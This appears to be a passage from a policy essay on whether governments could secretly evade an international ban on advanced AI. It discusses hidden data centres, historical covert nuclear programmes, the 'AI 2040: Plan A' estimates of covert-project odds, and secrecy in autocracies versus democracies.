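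A government could also hide the power supply. A hundred thousand H100s need about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce at least that much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that inspections would struggle to find a data centre that is under water or very well secured. It suggests checking the records of companies that supply other specialised parts, since a data centre needs much more than chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes acting earlier, with an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines, and tracking chips before there is any agreement to limit their use. That is sensible, because it is much easier to notice chips going into a bunker than to find them later.

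Governments have hidden large nuclear projects for years. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium, some of them at the same site. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Syria had nearly finished a secret reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007. Human sources and luck mattered in these cases at least as much as technical sensors. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, though, because they exclude any programme that stayed hidden.

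Enforcing the ban also requires governments to act on the violations they find. If a satellite image convinced the CIA but not America's allies, for example, the president might do nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only detection and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### The odds of success in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed estimate of whether a secret project would succeed comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. In July 2026 it published its slowdown plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends the plan but gives it only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

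The scenario includes a branch in which China attempts a covert project. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quoted the branch's conclusion that such a project would have less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough, so it would not be worth attempting. A comment on behalf of the team, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, gave a slightly different estimate, a chance of about 10 percent that a covert project would reach AI better than the top human experts, undetected, before 2040.

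The estimate depends mostly on how few chips the project would have. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team expects inspectors to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a cheat using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The team assumes the covert project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The project's share would be roughly a thirtieth of what the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team also assumes that monitors would notice if anyone used the best lawful AI systems to help with secret research.

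Better algorithms could make up for a thirtyfold shortage of chips. If the computing needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, as it has historically, the covert project could match what the leading laboratories did before the deal in about three years. If the deal slowed the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.4, this would take about ten. The forecast therefore depends heavily on suppressing research into better algorithms, which the plan tries to do. In the discussion of the scenario on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant asked what would happen if both governments learned of an extremely efficient method. Each could then run superintelligent systems without the other knowing, and the deal would survive only if both were so afraid of the technology that they chose not to.

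The estimate also doesn't transfer easily to a ban on autonomous AI. In *Plan A*, lawful AI keeps improving, so a secret project has to compete with laboratories that have far more chips. Under the ban there would be no lawful agents, so a secretly built AI agent of fairly modest ability could be the best in the world. That would make cheating more attractive than it is in *Plan A*.

Cheating can be a good bet for a government even when it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose success would gain it 100 points and getting caught would lose it 10. With an 8 percent chance of success and a 70 percent chance of getting caught, its expected gain would be 8 points and its expected loss 7, before the cost of the project. Doubling the penalty would raise the expected loss to 14 points, making cheating a clearly bad bet. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts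 that verification would also make success less valuable, because a government that has to keep its secret project small can't build up a large lead.

The reader who quoted the 10 percent figure thought that China would gain whatever happened to its secret project, because the deal would slow America down. But China would get that benefit by signing the deal, whether or not it cheated, and could lose it if its cheating were exposed. A better reason to cheat is as insurance against the deal failing. The team's comment put the chance that the deal would collapse or badly degrade before 2040 at about 50 percent. If it collapsed, a country with hidden chips and experienced researchers would start the new race ahead.

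Dave Friedman, who writes about technology and finance, doubts that China could join such a deal honestly. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he argues that China is good at building infrastructure and directing companies but poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of military work. He also argues that every verification scheme requires some trust, because each side would have to believe the other's first declaration of its chips. This objection is strongest for chips made in China, for which outsiders have no sales records of their own. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, some core work on inspection technology has not started or is behind schedule.

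Another critic's essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, asks what would count as proof of a violation. Radar can detect a missile launch, so each nuclear power knows that the other would see an attack. The essay compares AI monitoring to a world where a panel of quarrelling experts had to decide whether the missiles had taken off. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying each other's data centres. The scenario's team conceded in reply that the plan leaves governments to muddle through case by case, but called even this a significant improvement on the present. That may be true of disputes over lawful research, but the lack of a procedure is a serious gap when a project is covert, because a government that expects its rivals to argue for years about the evidence has less to fear from being caught.

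### Secrets in closed and open societies

A closed society can hide a state programme more easily, since an engineer who talked would risk a long prison sentence and no newspaper could print the story. American intelligence has had trouble using spies to overcome this secrecy. Between 2010 and 2012 China killed or imprisoned about 20 of the CIA's sources, according to The New York Times. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that human sources will matter even more as AI makes technical spying cheap and forgery easy. If so, the country that is best at catching spies will have a further advantage in hiding its programme.

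Democracies can also keep secrets, particularly from their own voters. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and few members of Congress knew its purpose, although Soviet spies had learned it. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the F-117 stealth aircraft until 1988, seven years after its first flight. Secrecy can even help new ideas. *Secret Innovation* presents a model in which researchers secretly test risky projects that a manager would reject in public for fear of political damage, and it cites satellites and the internet as ideas conceived by small, secretive American teams.

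The United States would find an AI programme harder to keep secret than an aircraft. The people who know how to build the strongest models work for private companies, many come from abroad, and some already distrust the armed forces. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract lapse. If the work also broke a treaty that Congress had turned into law, an employee who reported it could say that the government was committing a crime.

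How much this difference matters depends on how long a programme has to stay secret. The table assumes a constant chance of exposure each year, and its rates are only illustrations.

| Chance of exposure each year | Still secret after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% |

If a closed state faced the 5 percent yearly chance of exposure and an open one the 20 percent chance, the closed state would be more than five times as likely to keep a ten-year project secret, but only about 1.4 times as likely to keep a two-year project secret. Autocracies therefore have a larger advantage in secrecy if autonomous AI is slow and difficult to develop, though foreign intelligence agencies would also have more time to detect their projects. If it can be developed quickly, both kinds of government would be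 tempted to break the ban.

How strictly a state polices private AI could also affect its chances of hiding an AI programme of its own. An autocracy that enforced the ban strictly would know where most of the country's chips were and who could use them. It could send confiscated chips to a secret laboratory and offer jobs there to the people it caught. But it would have few illegal private laboratories left to blame if its programme were detected. A democracy with many of them could blame one for its own programme, at least until an employee spoke to the press.
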